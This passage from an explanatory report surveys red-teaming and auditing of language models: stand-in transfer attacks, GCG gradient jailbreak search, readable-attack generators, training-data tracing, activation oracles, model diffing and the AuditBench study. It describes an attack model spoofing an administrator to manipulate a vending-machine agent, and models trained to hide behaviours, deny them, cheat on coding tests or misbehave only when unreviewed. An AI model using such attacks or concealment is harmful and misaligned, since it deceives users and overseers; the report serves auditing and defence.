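If the assistant learns which open model the fiction writer was trained from and what sort of stories its developers used, it can tune its own copy of the open model on similar stories. It can attack this copy as often as needed, and it can also use gradients because it has the copy's weights. It then sends only the most promising openings to the real target.

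The benefit of a stand-in depends on $b$, the share of ordinary openings that make the real target fail, and $q$, the share that do so among openings that already made the stand-in fail. Assuming the target always gives the same answer to the same opening, the assistant needs an average of $1/b$ queries to find a failure without the stand-in and $1/q$ with it. If $b$ is 1 in 1,000 and $q$ is 5%, the stand-in reduces this from 1,000 queries to 20, even though 95% of the attacks don't transfer. If $b$ is also 5%, the stand-in doesn't reduce the number of queries at all. A transfer rate like $q$ therefore means little unless the researchers also report $b$.

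The idea became well known in 2023 through *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, the paper that introduced GCG, the gradient method mentioned earlier. OpenAI's *GPT-Red*, however, says that methods of this kind often have difficulty transferring to new models or settings. The paper makes this claim in a brief comment on earlier work while presenting a different approach, and doesn't test it.

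Later results are mixed. AutoRISE's saved prompts did better on GPT-4.1-mini, a close relative of a model it had practised on, than on the unrelated Phi-4-mini. The rival dataset did slightly worse on GPT-4.1-mini than on Phi-4-mini, so GPT-4.1-mini wasn't simply the easier target. This suggests that a related stand-in is more useful. But attacks that an early version of GPT-Red found on one OpenAI model often failed on others.

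OpenAI also replayed attacks from GPT-Red's training against models held out of that training, up to GPT-5.2. The attacks succeeded up to nearly twice as often on earlier GPT-5 models. Those models are related to the ones GPT-Red trained against, but they had also received less training against prompt injection, so they may just have been easier to attack. These results don't show how closely a stand-in has to match the target, or how detailed a description is needed to build a good one.

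A stand-in can also imitate a whole deployed system. The vending machine that GPT-Red attacked was in OpenAI's office, where an AI agent built by the company Andon Labs talked to customers on Slack, set prices and ordered stock. OpenAI gave GPT-Red a description of the system, a simulation to practise on and three goals:

- reduce the price of an expensive item to $0.50
- order a new item worth more than $100 and offer it for $0.50
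- cancel another customer's order

GPT-Red achieved all three. After trying many messages in the simulation, it found that adding false details could make a message look like it came from a trusted administrator, and this worked on the real machine.

The test shows that practice on a simulation can transfer to a real system, but not how much the description helped. OpenAI reports no run without the description, and none with the description but no simulation. GPT-Red could have learned from the description that administrators had special powers, or discovered this by trial and error. It had also learned in training to disguise instructions. In any case, the description covered the deployed system, so the test gives no evidence about the value of knowing how the agent's underlying model was trained.

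### Searching the training data

An assistant that has the tuning data itself can sometimes find in minutes a behavior it would never find with queries. In the earlier example, a fiction-writing target hurts a character only if the opening contains a particular first name and surname. If the target learned this from examples, an assistant with the tuning data could pick out the stories in which a character gets hurt and notice that they all contain the same name.

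Accidental lessons are more common than planted ones. *Chunky Post-Training* (Murray, Qi and colleagues, 2026) describes models that learn unintended patterns because their developers combine many separate datasets. The main example is Tülu 3, an open model whose developers released all its training data. In about 250 of the training examples, a user asks when a famous person invented something that person had not invented, and the model corrects the mistake. Tülu 3 overgeneralized from these examples and denied that Benjamin Franklin had invented the lightning rod.

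Murray and colleagues trained new models to check the cause. When they removed the corrections, or added examples that confirmed true inventions, the models denied fewer true facts. This is good evidence that the data caused the failure.

They also built TURF, a tool that traces a failure back to the training data. A language model lists ten features of every training prompt and ten of every training answer. For a given failure, TURF finds the 1,000 answer features that best match what went wrong, then counts how often each prompt feature accompanies them. Tülu 3 sometimes wrote unwanted code when a request was formally worded, and TURF linked 831 of the 1,000 matches to formal vocabulary in the prompts. The word "elucidate" appears about 2,000 times in the data, and 85% of those uses are in one coding dataset.

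An attacker would work in the other direction, from a pattern in the data to an input that exploits it. Two of the paper's experiments show that this can work, although people designed the inputs. In one maths dataset, 23% of the prompts contain LaTeX, a notation for typesetting formulas, compared with 0.07% in the other maths datasets, and 65% of its answers call a Python library that Tülu 3 can't run. When the researchers added LaTeX to other maths problems without changing their meaning, Tülu 3 used the library 50% more, often made up the library's output and got fewer answers right.

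In the second experiment, the researchers rearranged 1,500 logic questions to match the layout of a set of training tasks that call for very short answers. Tülu 3's answers became 70% shorter on average, and its accuracy fell by 14%. Another model, Qwen2-7B, barely changed, so Tülu 3's training was probably responsible.

For the fiction writer, the pattern might be kitchen safety notices that are written as numbered steps and describe burns. An assistant that found these notices in the tuning data could write Ana's story as numbered steps and check whether she burns her hand.

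Murray and colleagues automated part of this process with SURF, which searches by querying the target. It combines up to five prompt features taken from Tülu 3's training data, has a model write prompts with those features, and favours the features that appear in the most successful prompts. Of seven targets, Tülu 3 had the highest failure rate for three of the five behaviours they tested. The search may have been more effective on Tülu 3 because the features came from its own data, or Tülu 3 may simply be a weaker model. The researchers did not run the search with features from another source, so their results don't show which explanation is right. SURF also found many failures in closed models such as Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.1, so features can be useful even when they don't come from the target's own data.

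### What an auditor gained from the data

The closest thing to a direct comparison comes from work on a related problem, detecting malicious fine-tuning. Some companies let customers tune a model on their own data, and a customer can use this to remove its safeguards, even with examples that each look harmless. *Detecting Adversarial Fine-tuning with Auditing Agents* (Egler, Schulman and Carlini, 2025) used an agent based on Claude Sonnet 4 to look for such cases. The agent examined eight maliciously tuned models and five harmless ones, auditing every model 20 times with each set of tools, and gave each a risk score from 0 to 10.

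The table shows how many malicious models the agent detected when the threshold allowed false alarms in 1% of audits of harmless models. The last column is the AUROC, the probability that a malicious model gets a higher score than a harmless one, with ties counted as half. Guessing would give an AUROC of 0.5.

| What the agent could use | Detected at 1% false alarms | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Queries to the model before and after tuning | 1.4% | 0.563 |
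| The tuning data | 23.1% | 0.849 |
| Queries and data | 20.3% | 0.788 |
| Queries, data and an adaptable set of harmful requests | 47.7% | 0.865 |
| All of these, with summaries of the data and the ability to run code | 56.2% | 0.811 |

The adaptable requests let the agent use what it had read. In one case, the data taught the model a cipher. The agent read three examples, worked out the cipher and used it to send a harmful question to both the original model and the tuned one. The original model gave a confused reply, but the tuned model gave a harmful answer in the same cipher. An auditor that sent only ordinary questions would have had little reason to suspect the tuned model.

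The detection rates are less precise than they look because each set of tools had only 100 audits of harmless models, so a 1% false alarm rate depends on a single audit. When Egler and colleagues removed only code execution from the full set of tools, detection at that rate fell from 56.2% to 4.2%, but at a 5% false alarm rate the two versions were almost equal. The AUROC is more reliable, and by that measure too the data was far more useful than queries.

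This result probably exaggerates what a red-team assistant would gain from ordinary training data. The malicious datasets were made to teach the failure, so most of them contained clues to it. One exception contained only number sequences written by a misaligned model, with nothing suspicious to read. Many ordinary failures come from what the data leaves out, such as kitchen accidents, and an assistant can't find those gaps by searching for suspicious stories. The study also measured whether the agent recognised a bad model, not how many adversarial inputs it found.

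### An experiment that would measure the difference

There is very little evidence from tests of the same attacker on the same target with and without a description of the target's training. Such an experiment would not be hard to design. Researchers could fine-tune many models to write fiction, each with a different gap in its training data. For example, one model's data might include injuries only from weapons, and another's only from falls. The targets should be new, because the attacker's own training data may already describe a well-known model.

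The same attacker would then have the same number of queries to make each target hurt a character, with the same judge and the same rules about permitted openings. Only the information would change:

1. No description beyond the goal.
2. The target's intended behaviour.
3. A summary of its training.
4. Its full training data, with a search tool.
5. A summary of a different target's training.

The last condition matters because any extra text might give the attacker new ideas. If the wrong summary helped as much as the right one, the benefit would not come from knowing about the target.

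The main measure would be the share of targets on which the attacker finds an opening that makes the target fail again when the researchers retest it. If a description raised this share from 10% to 20%, the researchers would need about 200 targets in each condition for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. They could use fewer if they tested every condition on the same targets.

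They should also vary the number of queries. A summary that points to kitchen accidents could keep an attacker with ten queries from wasting them on sword fights, but an attacker with 10,000 would probably try kitchen accidents anyway. If the trigger is rare, like the two names, the training data could still be useful even after a million queries.

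## What do the target's weights add?

A summary of the fiction writer's training might lead an assistant to try kitchen accidents, but the assistant would still have to find an opening that worked by trial and error. With the weights, it can estimate how each word change would affect the chance of an injury. It can also read or alter the target's activations mid-story, and compare the target with the open model it came from. It can run as many tests on its own copy as its computers allow, with no query limit and no provider that might notice.

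The assistant can use gradients to directly find an input that makes the target fail. Activations and comparisons usually give it a hypothesis, such as that the target is less careful when a story involves heat. The assistant then has to write an opening that demonstrates this behavior.

### Ranking 640,000 changes at once

The best-known gradient method is greedy coordinate gradient search (GCG), which Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*. The attacker first chooses the answer it wants, $y^*$, such as "She slips and burns her arm." The loss is low when the target is likely to give that answer:

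$$L(x) = -\log p_t(y^* \mid x).$$

A loss of 4 means a probability of about 1.8%, and a loss of 2 means about 13.5%. For jailbreaks, Zou and colleagues used only the first few words of a compliant answer as $y^*$. There are many ways to comply with a request, and a model that starts to comply usually continues.

The attacker may change a fixed number of tokens, here 20 at the end of the request. A vocabulary of 32,000 tokens gives 20 × 32,000 = 640,000 possible single swaps. Testing them all would take 640,000 runs of the target to choose one change.

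Gradients provide a shortcut. The target receives each token as a list of 32,000 numbers, with a 1 for the token that is there and a 0 for every other. A backward pass works back through the model from the loss and calculates how sensitive the loss is to each of these numbers. If $g_{i,v}$ is the result for token $v$ at position $i$, then replacing the current token $u$ with $v$ changes the loss by roughly

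$$g_{i,v} - g_{i,u}.$$

One backward pass therefore ranks all 640,000 swaps, though only approximately. GCG uses the ranking as follows:

1. The program calculates the gradients for the current text.
2. For each of the 20 positions, it shortlists the 256 most promising tokens, which gives 5,120 swaps.
3. It picks 512 of these swaps at random.
4. It runs the target on all 512 changed texts and calculates the exact loss for each.
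5. It keeps the text with the lowest loss and starts again.

Zou and colleagues ran 500 rounds, for a total of 256,000 exact tests, which is fewer than a single round would have taken without the shortlist.

### Why the estimate can mislead

A smaller fiction writer shows what can go wrong. Its opening is "Ana runs down the ___ stairs", the wanted answer is "She slips", and only five words can fill the gap. The target represents each word by one number, $e$, for how wet the stairs are, and the loss is

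$$L = 4 - 2e + \tfrac{1}{2}e^2.$$

The current word is "dry", with $e = 0$. The slope there is −2, so the estimated change in loss for any other word is $-2e$.

| Word | $e$ | Estimated change in loss | Exact change | Probability of "She slips" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| carpeted | −1 | +2 | +2.5 | 0.15% |
| dry | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1.8% |
| damp | 1 | −2 | −1.5 | 8.2% |
| wet | 2 | −4 | −2 | 13.5% |
| flooded | 6 | −12 | +6 | 0.005% |

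The estimate puts "flooded" first, but in this toy example Ana hardly ever slips on flooded stairs because she turns back at the top. The slope at "dry" correctly indicates that a little water makes a slip more likely, but it doesn't apply as far away as "flooded". With a shortlist of two, GCG would compute the exact losses for "flooded" and "wet" and choose "wet". The exact losses correct a bad ranking as long as at least one good word makes the shortlist.

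Real models represent a word by thousands of numbers, so a swap has a direction as well as a distance. *TAO-Attack* (2026) points out that GCG's ranking mixes the two, so a distant token can outrank a nearer one that lies in a better direction. Its own method considers direction first. *May I have your Attention?* (2025) argues that the usual gradients add little to the search, because they can't predict the effect of a change as large as swapping a whole token.

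*Fast Adversarial Attacks with Gradient Prediction* (2026) predicts the gradients from the model's forward pass instead of computing them with a backward pass, then tests the shortlisted swaps the same way GCG does. Predicting the gradients is reasonable if the shortlist only has to be roughly right.

GCG also changes one token at a time, so nothing may guide its search toward a trigger that needs a particular first name and surname together.

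### What gradient search achieved, and what it costs

Zou and colleagues first tried to make models produce exact harmful strings. GCG succeeded on 88% of the strings with Vicuna-7B and 57% with Llama 2 7B, while AutoPrompt, an older method, succeeded on 25% and 3%. Both methods use gradients to shortlist token swaps, but AutoPrompt chooses one position in advance each round, while GCG compares swaps at all 20 positions, a small change that greatly improved the results.

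The team also tested its attack on harmful requests, where any compliant answer counted, and reported success on 99% with Vicuna and 56% with Llama 2. These figures are less certain than results for exact strings, which are easy to judge. *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models* (2023), which followed the team's scoring, counted an attack as successful if the answer contained none of a list of phrases such as "I'm sorry" or "illegal". A refusal worded differently would therefore count as a success, and so would nonsense.

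GCG can also search for a single piece of text that works with many requests. It adds up the gradients over the requests, and adds a new request only once the text works on the earlier ones. Text optimized on 25 requests worked on 84% of 100 new ones with Llama 2. For the fiction writer, this would be a phrase that gets a character hurt whatever the story is about, a more serious fault than one bad opening.

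These results are dated, as the models are old and more than 30 methods have since been derived from GCG. *Breadth Beats Depth* (2026) describes several that change the answer they try to elicit, the starting text or where the new tokens go. Its own method runs many short searches and chooses which ones to continue.

In *Claudini* (2026), coding agents rewrote the search algorithm, much as AutoRISE's agent rewrote a black-box attack program. The main task was a harmless one, finding 15 tokens that make a model produce ten random tokens. Random tokens have no meaning to exploit, so the task tests only how well an algorithm searches.

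For comparison, the researchers tuned the settings of 25 existing methods, with 100 trials each. By its sixth experiment, Claude Opus 4.6 had beaten the best of these methods, and by its 82nd it had reached a loss about ten times lower than that method's. The resulting algorithm also beat the older ones at prompt injection against a model trained to resist it, although Claude had not used that model or task to develop the algorithm.

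The agent mostly recombined existing ideas. When it started with only GCG, its best loss was 2.12, even though it had internet access, compared with 0.12 when it started with the full library of methods. GPT-5.5 was the only agent tested that found that a 15-token input leaves enough room to ask the model to repeat the ten tokens.

*Claudini* allowed $10^{17}$ arithmetic operations per search on this task. At the usual rate of two operations per weight per token, a model with 7 billion weights could process a 25-token text about 290,000 times within that limit, which is close to GCG's original budget. *GPT, But Backwards* (2025) used GCG for another harmless task, recovering the input that had produced a known output, and needed about 490,000 runs of the model per search. A developer can run searches this large for a few important failures, but hardly for every kind of accident in every kind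 of story.

### Attackers that write readable text

GCG usually produces a string of unrelated tokens. There are about $10^{90}$ possible strings of 20 tokens, so no ordinary user will type that one by accident. The fiction writer's rules exclude such strings, and a filter that rejects improbable text can block them. Deliberate attackers could still run the same search on published weights, or try a string found on another model in case it transfers.

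Paulus, Zharmagambetov and colleagues (2024), in *AdvPrompter*, trained a language model to write readable additions to a request instead. If $x$ is the request and $q$ is the addition, they minimised

$$-\sum_k \frac{1}{k}\log p_t(y^*_k \mid x, q, y^*_{<k}) \;-\; \lambda \sum_j \log p_b(q_j \mid x, q_{<j}),$$

where $y^*_{<k}$ means the tokens before the $k$-th, and $p_b$ is the probability under an ordinary language model. The first sum is small when the target is likely to give the wanted answer, with extra weight on its first words. The second is small when the addition reads naturally, and $\lambda$ sets the balance.

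The training alternates between two steps:

1. The attacker suggests possible next tokens for an addition. The program scores them with the formula, keeps the best and builds up the addition token by token.
2. The attacker trains on the additions found in this way, so its suggestions are better in the next round.

The attacker might learn to add "while reading a letter" to a story in which Ana carries soup upstairs. After training, it writes an addition in one to two seconds, whereas earlier search methods took between 20 minutes and several hours. These times don't include training the attacker, which is worthwhile only if the developer wants many inputs.

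AdvPrompter needs the target's token probabilities, which anyone with the weights can compute, but not its gradients.

Hardy, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *ASTPrompter*, measured naturalness with the target's own probabilities. They wanted failures that could arise in normal conversation. The attacker adds some text $a$, of $n$ tokens, to a harmless conversation $s$, and the target continues with $y$. The reward is

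$$\alpha\,u(y) + \zeta\,u(a,y) + \frac{\gamma}{n}\log p_t(a \mid s),$$

where $u$ is the probability that the safety classifier Llama Guard 3 gives to the text being unsafe. The weight $\gamma$ sets the price of unnatural wording.

Suppose a natural story opening scores 0.3 on the two unsafe terms together, with an average log-probability of −2 per token. A jumbled opening scores 0.9, with an average of −6. At $\gamma = 0.1$, their rewards are 0.1 and 0.3, so the attacker learns to write jumbled openings. At $\gamma = 0.2$, the rewards are −0.1 and −0.3, so it learns to write natural ones. Hardy and colleagues varied $\gamma$ to produce attackers with different balances between unsafe scores and natural text.

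They reported a success rate 5.1 times higher than that of existing approaches on Llama 3.1 8B, with text that the target was 2.1 times more likely to write. But they attacked models without safety tuning, so the result is weak evidence about chatbots. They also found that natural text drew unsafe continuations more often, yet an attacker trained only to succeed drifted towards unnatural text. A developer who wants readable attacks apparently has to reward them explicitly.

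Li and colleagues extended this approach in 2025 by training investigator agents. They collected ordinary prompts and the target's answers, then trained an attacker to predict the prompt from the answer. Next, the attacker wrote several prompts for each desired answer and learned to prefer those that made the answer more probable. In later rounds, it lost reward for writing prompts that earlier versions would have written.

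This penalty discourages later versions from asking the target to repeat the answer. To get "over the lazy dog", they might instead begin with "The quick brown fox jumps". On a subset of the harmful requests that Zou and colleagues collected, the investigators succeeded on 100% against Llama 3.1 8B and 98% against Llama 3.3 70B.

By 2026, attackers such as GPT-Red were writing readable inputs without access to the target's weights. Gradient search has also improved, but producing readable attacks no longer seems to be a strong reason to want the weights.

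### Reading and editing activations

The fiction writer may come close to hurting Ana without any sign of it in the finished sentence, but the model's activations could reveal this. Activations are the lists of numbers, often several thousand long, that each layer produces at every token. People can't read them directly.

A sparse autoencoder breaks such a list into parts that may be easier to interpret. It is a small network that learns a large set of patterns $d_k$ and rewrites each list $h$ as

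$$h \approx \sum_k a_k d_k,$$

with most of the $a_k$ equal to zero. Researchers label a pattern by looking at the texts in which it is strongest. If a pattern linked to burns is strong whenever Ana picks up a pot, the assistant has a reason to write more stories about pots.

Steering changes the activations instead. While the target writes, the program adds a chosen pattern $v$, scaled by $\alpha$, to the activations $h$, giving $h + \alpha v$. If a small $\alpha$ in the direction of "burns" makes the target scald Ana, the assistant may suspect that a hotter kitchen would do the same.

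An activation oracle lets the assistant ask about activations in ordinary language. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, started with a copy of the target and trained it to accept activations as part of its prompt. The prompt contains placeholder tokens, and after the second layer the program adds the target's activations to those of the placeholders. If $h$ belongs to the placeholder and $v$ comes from the target, the result is

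$$h' = h + \lVert h \rVert \frac{v}{\lVert v \rVert}.$$

The scaling stops a very large or very small $v$ from disrupting the oracle. The oracle learned from about a million training examples to answer questions about a model's instructions, classify texts, and predict the words before or after a passage from the passage's activations. Training took 10 GPU-hours for an 8-billion-parameter model and 90 GPU-hours for a 70-billion-parameter model.

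One test used models that give hints about a secret word but never say it. The oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method of reading a model's internals. The gap was smaller on another test, with hidden instructions, at 59% to 52%. The oracle matched or beat the best black-box method on two of three tests of this kind.

Karvonen and colleagues warn that the oracle is often wrong and answers even when its confidence is low. It may also reconstruct the surrounding text from the activations and infer its answer from that, as any reader of the text could. If Ana's opening mentions a ladder, the oracle could infer "a fall" from the text alone, so that answer may reveal nothing about the target.

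In *Building Better Activation Oracles*, Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026) tried to reduce these problems by giving the oracle activations from five layers at once and writing training questions that were hard to answer from the text alone. The answers became less vague, but the team considered the gains in capability marginal.

Their most practical suggestion is to ask the same question several times. In a version of the word game, 46.6% of the oracle's answers were correct. When the team kept only answers on which at least eight of ten samples agreed, 94.3% were correct, but only 19.4% of the cases had such an answer. This is worthwhile for an assistant with plenty of stories to examine, since it has to run further tests on each false lead.

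### Comparing the target with an earlier version

An assistant that also has the model from which the target was tuned can look for what the tuning changed, a technique called model diffing. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, ran both versions on 10,000 ordinary web texts that had nothing to do with the tuning. For each of the first five tokens, they calculated the average difference in the middle layer:

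$$\bar{\delta}_j = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\left(h^{\text{tuned}}_{n,j} - h^{\text{base}}_{n,j}\right).$$

They then translated $\bar{\delta}_j$ into the words it most resembled and used it to steer the tuned model. One model had learned false facts about baking. When they steered this model and asked for a joke about a barista and a physicist, it wrote about a method for making cakes.

An agent based on GPT-5 received these clues for 33 tuned models and could send five prompts to both versions of each. It identified the broad subject of the tuning for 91% of them. Without the clues, it identified the subject for 39%, even with 50 prompts. It identified the details for 30% with the clues and 1% without them.

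Minder and colleagues do not expect such clear traces in ordinary models. Each model's tuning examples all shared a theme, which the model had apparently learned to apply everywhere. When the team mixed in an equal amount of unrelated text, no agent reliably identified even the broad subject. Broad chat tuning left few or no traces. The method might reveal that the fiction writer's 5,000 stories were full of fights, but the assistant would still have to notice that the stories lacked kitchens.

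The weights themselves can be compared too. *Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing*, a paper at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, subtracts the original weights from the tuned ones. Singular value decomposition splits the difference for each weight matrix into simple patterns, ordered by size:

$$W_{\text{tuned}} - W_{\text{base}} = \sum_k \sigma_k u_k v_k^\top.$$

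The method keeps only the largest pattern, which often isolates the behaviour that the tuning introduced. It worked much better than earlier methods on AuditBench models that had learned their behaviour from synthetic documents, but hardly helped with models trained on example conversations. Sheshadri and colleagues had already found the conversation-trained models harder to audit.

The paper's other method compares the two models' scores for the next token and exaggerates the difference. Suppose the original model scores "smiles" 5 and "slips" 0, while the tuned one scores them 6 and 2. If these are the only choices, tuning has raised the chance of "slips" from 0.7% to 1.8%, a change that a few samples probably wouldn't reveal. Adding five times the change in scores to the tuned model's scores gives 11 for "smiles" and 12 for "slips", so the program writes "slips".

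This method needs token scores but not weights. It did about as well as the first method, and it still worked when a reference model with a safety prompt replaced the original.

*Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (Kane, Jiao and colleagues, 2026) tests for a suspected hidden behaviour by training the target on blatant examples of it, while allowing only a small share of the trainable weights to change. A model that already has the behaviour in some hidden form should learn to show it openly with fewer changes than a model that doesn't.

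Five models were trained to misbehave only when their instructions said that nobody would review the answers. Ten attacks using prefills and personas did not distinguish these models from harmless controls. Training 5% of the weights distinguished all five from their controls.

The method also gave a plausible result on an ordinary open model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. Training 5% of the weights brought out 64% as much false reporting of code execution as training all of them. The figure was zero for angry outbursts and for recommending hard drugs. A large search by other researchers had found prompts that brought out the false reporting, but none that brought out the other two behaviours.

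Each run on the smaller models took between 14 and 89 minutes on one GPU, and a proper test needs several runs with comparison models or behaviours. The auditor also has to suspect the behaviour in advance. Kane and colleagues haven't measured how often the method raises false alarms or misses something.

### From a hypothesis to an input

If the assistant steers the fiction writer's activations so that it writes a story in which Ana is hurt, it has made an altered model fail, and no user can make that alteration by supplying a story opening. The assistant has found an adversarial input only when it writes an opening from $X$ on which the unaltered target fails.

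Suppose an activation oracle outputs "heat" in eight of ten samples when asked what the story might lead to. The assistant can write 20 openings with hot soup and 20 matching ones with cold soup, then run each 50 times. If somebody gets hurt in 30 of the 1,000 hot-soup stories and 2 of the 1,000 cold-soup stories, the assistant has good evidence that heat matters. It can then retest the worst hot-soup opening and give it to the developer. If the two rates are about the same, it should drop the idea.

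Minder and colleagues' agent did a simple version of this by sending the same prompts to both models and revising its guess. It identified 82% of the broad subjects from the clues alone, and 91% after using the five prompts as well. Li and colleagues automated a similar step for goals stated in ordinary language. Their system writes an answer that would meet the goal, then looks for a prompt that makes the target likely to give it.

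Many findings will not pass such a test, even if they are true. A model that avoids burns has to recognise situations where somebody might get burnt, so a strong "burn" pattern may mean its training worked. Activation tools also may not justify the extra effort. Karvonen and colleagues found that simple prompting did well at detecting made-up facts, and Bauer and colleagues say that reading a model's written reasoning often gives the same insight as their oracle.

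An assistant with its own copy of the target can make even a vague hypothesis useful by testing it privately. Against a live target, blind sampling needed about 3 million queries to find the two names that trigger an injury. With its own copy, the assistant can try all million combinations once, which takes about as many model runs as four GCG searches. But it must already suspect that names are the trigger. The method from Kane and colleagues might reveal the target's hidden tendency to hurt characters, but not what triggers it.

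## Which kind of access finds more on the same targets?

An assistant with the target's weights can do everything that one limited to queries can do, so in principle it should never find less. To test whether it finds more in practice, researchers have to keep the targets, the investigator and the scoring the same and change only the tools. AuditBench, by Sheshadri and colleagues, comes closest to this.

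### 56 models trained not to confess

The targets are 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B Instruct. Each plays a fictional assistant called PRISM-4 and has one of 14 hidden behaviours. Some of these, such as flattering the user, appear in ordinary conversation, while others need a particular setting. For example, one model gives only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers, another favours Russia's interests in policy discussions, and a third makes up citations when a user asks for sources on AI safety.

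The researchers planted each behaviour in two ways. For transcript training, they tuned the model on 3,000 conversations in which the assistant showed the behaviour, plus 3,000 ordinary ones. For document training, they trained it on 40,000 invented documents about tests in which evaluators observed the behaviour in PRISM-4. A model trained on these documents shows the behaviour when its instructions say it is PRISM-4.

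Many of the models then admitted to the behaviour when asked, which would have made them poor stand-ins for a model that hides its faults. According to the post in which Sheshadri and colleagues announced the benchmark in March 2026, transcript-trained models confessed on about 9% of test prompts and document-trained models on about 51%. The team therefore trained them not to:

1. One model writes attacks meant to draw out an admission, such as direct questions, role play or prefilled answers.
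2. A second model, with instructions to show the behaviour and deny having it, answers them.
3. A classifier scores how much each answer gives away.
4. Another model rewrites the revealing answers to remove the admission.

In the milder version of this training, the target learns to imitate the rewritten answers. In the stronger version, which uses Kahneman–Tversky optimisation (KTO), the target also learns from the original confessions as examples of what to avoid. Both versions include demonstrations of the behaviour so that the target doesn't lose it. In the March figures, KTO reduced confessions to about 1% for transcript-trained models and 2% for document-trained ones. Combining 14 behaviours, two ways of planting them and two kinds of training against confession gives 56 targets.

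The team later found that about 11% of the KTO training pairs trained the target to write a user's message instead of its own answer. The team corrected the data, retrained the affected models and repeated the experiments. The audit results below come from the corrected version.

The investigator was an agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model. It could always chat with the target and set the target's instructions, and in 12 of the 13 set-ups it had one extra tool. After writing 25,000 tokens, it made ten guesses about the hidden behaviour, and a classifier counted the run as a success if any guess was right. The agent investigated every target 16 times with each set-up, or 896 runs per set-up.

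### A helper model made the biggest difference

The table gives the share of runs in which the agent named the behaviour. A "helper" is the second model that writes inputs in batches.

| What the agent had besides chat | Access the tool needs | Success rate per run |
|---|---|---|
| Raw text completion, with a helper | Black-box | 58.0% |
| User persona sampling, with a helper | Black-box | 53.2% |
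| Prefilling, with a helper | Black-box | 51.6% |
| Nothing | Black-box | 35.5% |
| Any of these three techniques, without a helper | Black-box | 34.5–35.0% |
| Saved Petri conversations | Black-box | 30.9% |
| Steering towards honesty | White-box | 22.3% |

The three sampling techniques did not help the agent when it had to write the inputs itself, but they raised the success rate by 16 to 23 points when it had a helper.

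Most of this gain came from the document-trained models. Text completion with a helper succeeded in 86.6% of runs on those with the milder training against confession and 82.6% on those with KTO. The four groups of targets are the same size, so the overall rate of 58.0% implies a rate of only about 31% on the transcript-trained models. Text completion asks a model to continue a document, and the document-trained models had learned their behaviour from documents about PRISM-4, so the tool may have worked partly by getting them to repeat their training data. Developers don't usually train ordinary models on thousands of accurate reports about their hidden faults, so the tool would probably do less well on them.

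Five of the tools were white-box: two kinds of steering, sparse autoencoders, activation oracles and the logit lens, which converts activations from a middle layer into next-word predictions. Their average effect depended on how the researchers had trained the target.

| How the behaviour was planted | Training against confession | Effect of white-box tools compared with chat alone |
|---|---|---|
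| Documents | Milder | +6.7 points (46.9% against 40.2%) |
| Transcripts | Milder | Less than 1 point either way |
| Documents | KTO | −3.5 points |
| Transcripts | KTO | −3.8 points |

Honesty steering lowers these averages. Judging by the group figures, the other four white-box tools succeeded 38% to 39% of the time overall, slightly better than chat alone. But on the hardest group, the transcript-trained models with KTO, none of the 12 tools beat chat by more than 2.1 points, and nine did worse than chat. How the target was trained mattered at least as much as which tool was used. Average success across the tools was 51.3% on the easiest group and 22.2% on the hardest.

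The averages also hide large differences between behaviours. One document-trained model was sceptical of AI regulation when users discussed specific laws. The agent noticed this in one of 16 runs with chat alone, eight with a sparse autoencoder, 14 with an activation oracle and 15 with either prefilling or text completion, each with a helper. The autoencoder revealed patterns related to AI governance, a white-box clue that led the agent to ask a useful question about AI policy. However, this target was one of 12 that the researchers had used to tune their tools.

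No white-box tool helped with the model that favoured Anthropic researchers. User persona sampling with a helper revealed the behaviour in 15 of 16 runs on the document-trained version and 14 of 16 on the transcript-trained version. When the target wrote the user's side of the conversation, it often produced people who said they worked at Anthropic. The agent then compared how the target treated staff from different AI companies. Black-box access was enough here to reveal what triggered the behaviour, which blind sampling could easily have missed.

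Petri's conversations helped the agent identify some behaviours but made it less successful with others. For the model that defers to mistaken users, the agent succeeded in 41 of 64 runs with the conversations and 17 without them. For the model that withholds information to protect animals, it succeeded in 37 runs with them and 60 without.

### Why good evidence didn't always help

Sheshadri and colleagues also tested the tools without the agent. They gave each tool's output to a model and asked it for ten guesses at the behaviour, or had a judge decide whether individual outputs contained strong evidence of it. Some tools that did well on these tests helped the agent little. They call this the tool-to-agent gap and suggest three causes.

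Agents neglect good tools. An agent given text completion without a helper never used it in two thirds of runs. With a helper, text completion reliably revealed certain behaviours of the document-trained models, but without one, the agent found them in only about 15% of runs. The agent also wasted prefills on words the target would probably have written anyway.

A tool can also distract an agent from something that works. Agents that read Petri's summaries sent the target about a third as many test messages as agents with chat alone. Half of these agents used their messages to test ideas from the summaries, such as self-preservation, which had nothing to do with most of the planted behaviours. Under honesty steering, models often reported faults they didn't have, and the agent investigated those instead. On the easiest group, Petri lowered the success rate by 5 points and honesty steering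 by 11.

Finally, the agent could have the right evidence and still make the wrong guess. One target cheated on impossible programming problems by writing code that gave the expected answers to the tests. The sparse autoencoder revealed patterns for the input and output formats of competitive programming problems, but the agent asked general questions about puzzles and coding and never tested for the cheating. In another case, Petri's summaries described a target that grew more enthusiastic as a conversation went on, and the agent mistook this for flattery.

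Evidence looks much clearer to a judge who already knows the answer than to an investigator who doesn't. If an activation oracle outputs "heat", "mother", "Tuesday" and 200 other words for the fiction writer, a judge who knows about the kitchen accidents will immediately pick out "heat". The investigator doesn't know about the accidents and has to decide which of the words to test.

A more capable agent might close some of this gap, and the researchers expect the choice of helper to matter less as agents improve. Claude Haiku 4.5 was already a small model when they chose it, so the results are better evidence of what such a small agent can use than of what the tools can reveal.

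### A tool is not the same as a level of access

AuditBench doesn't show that auditors can do without the weights, because the agent had only one extra tool at a time. An auditor with the weights could use both an activation oracle and text completion with a helper in the same investigation. The right comparison would be between the full set of black-box tools and that set plus the white-box tools, but the researchers did not run it.

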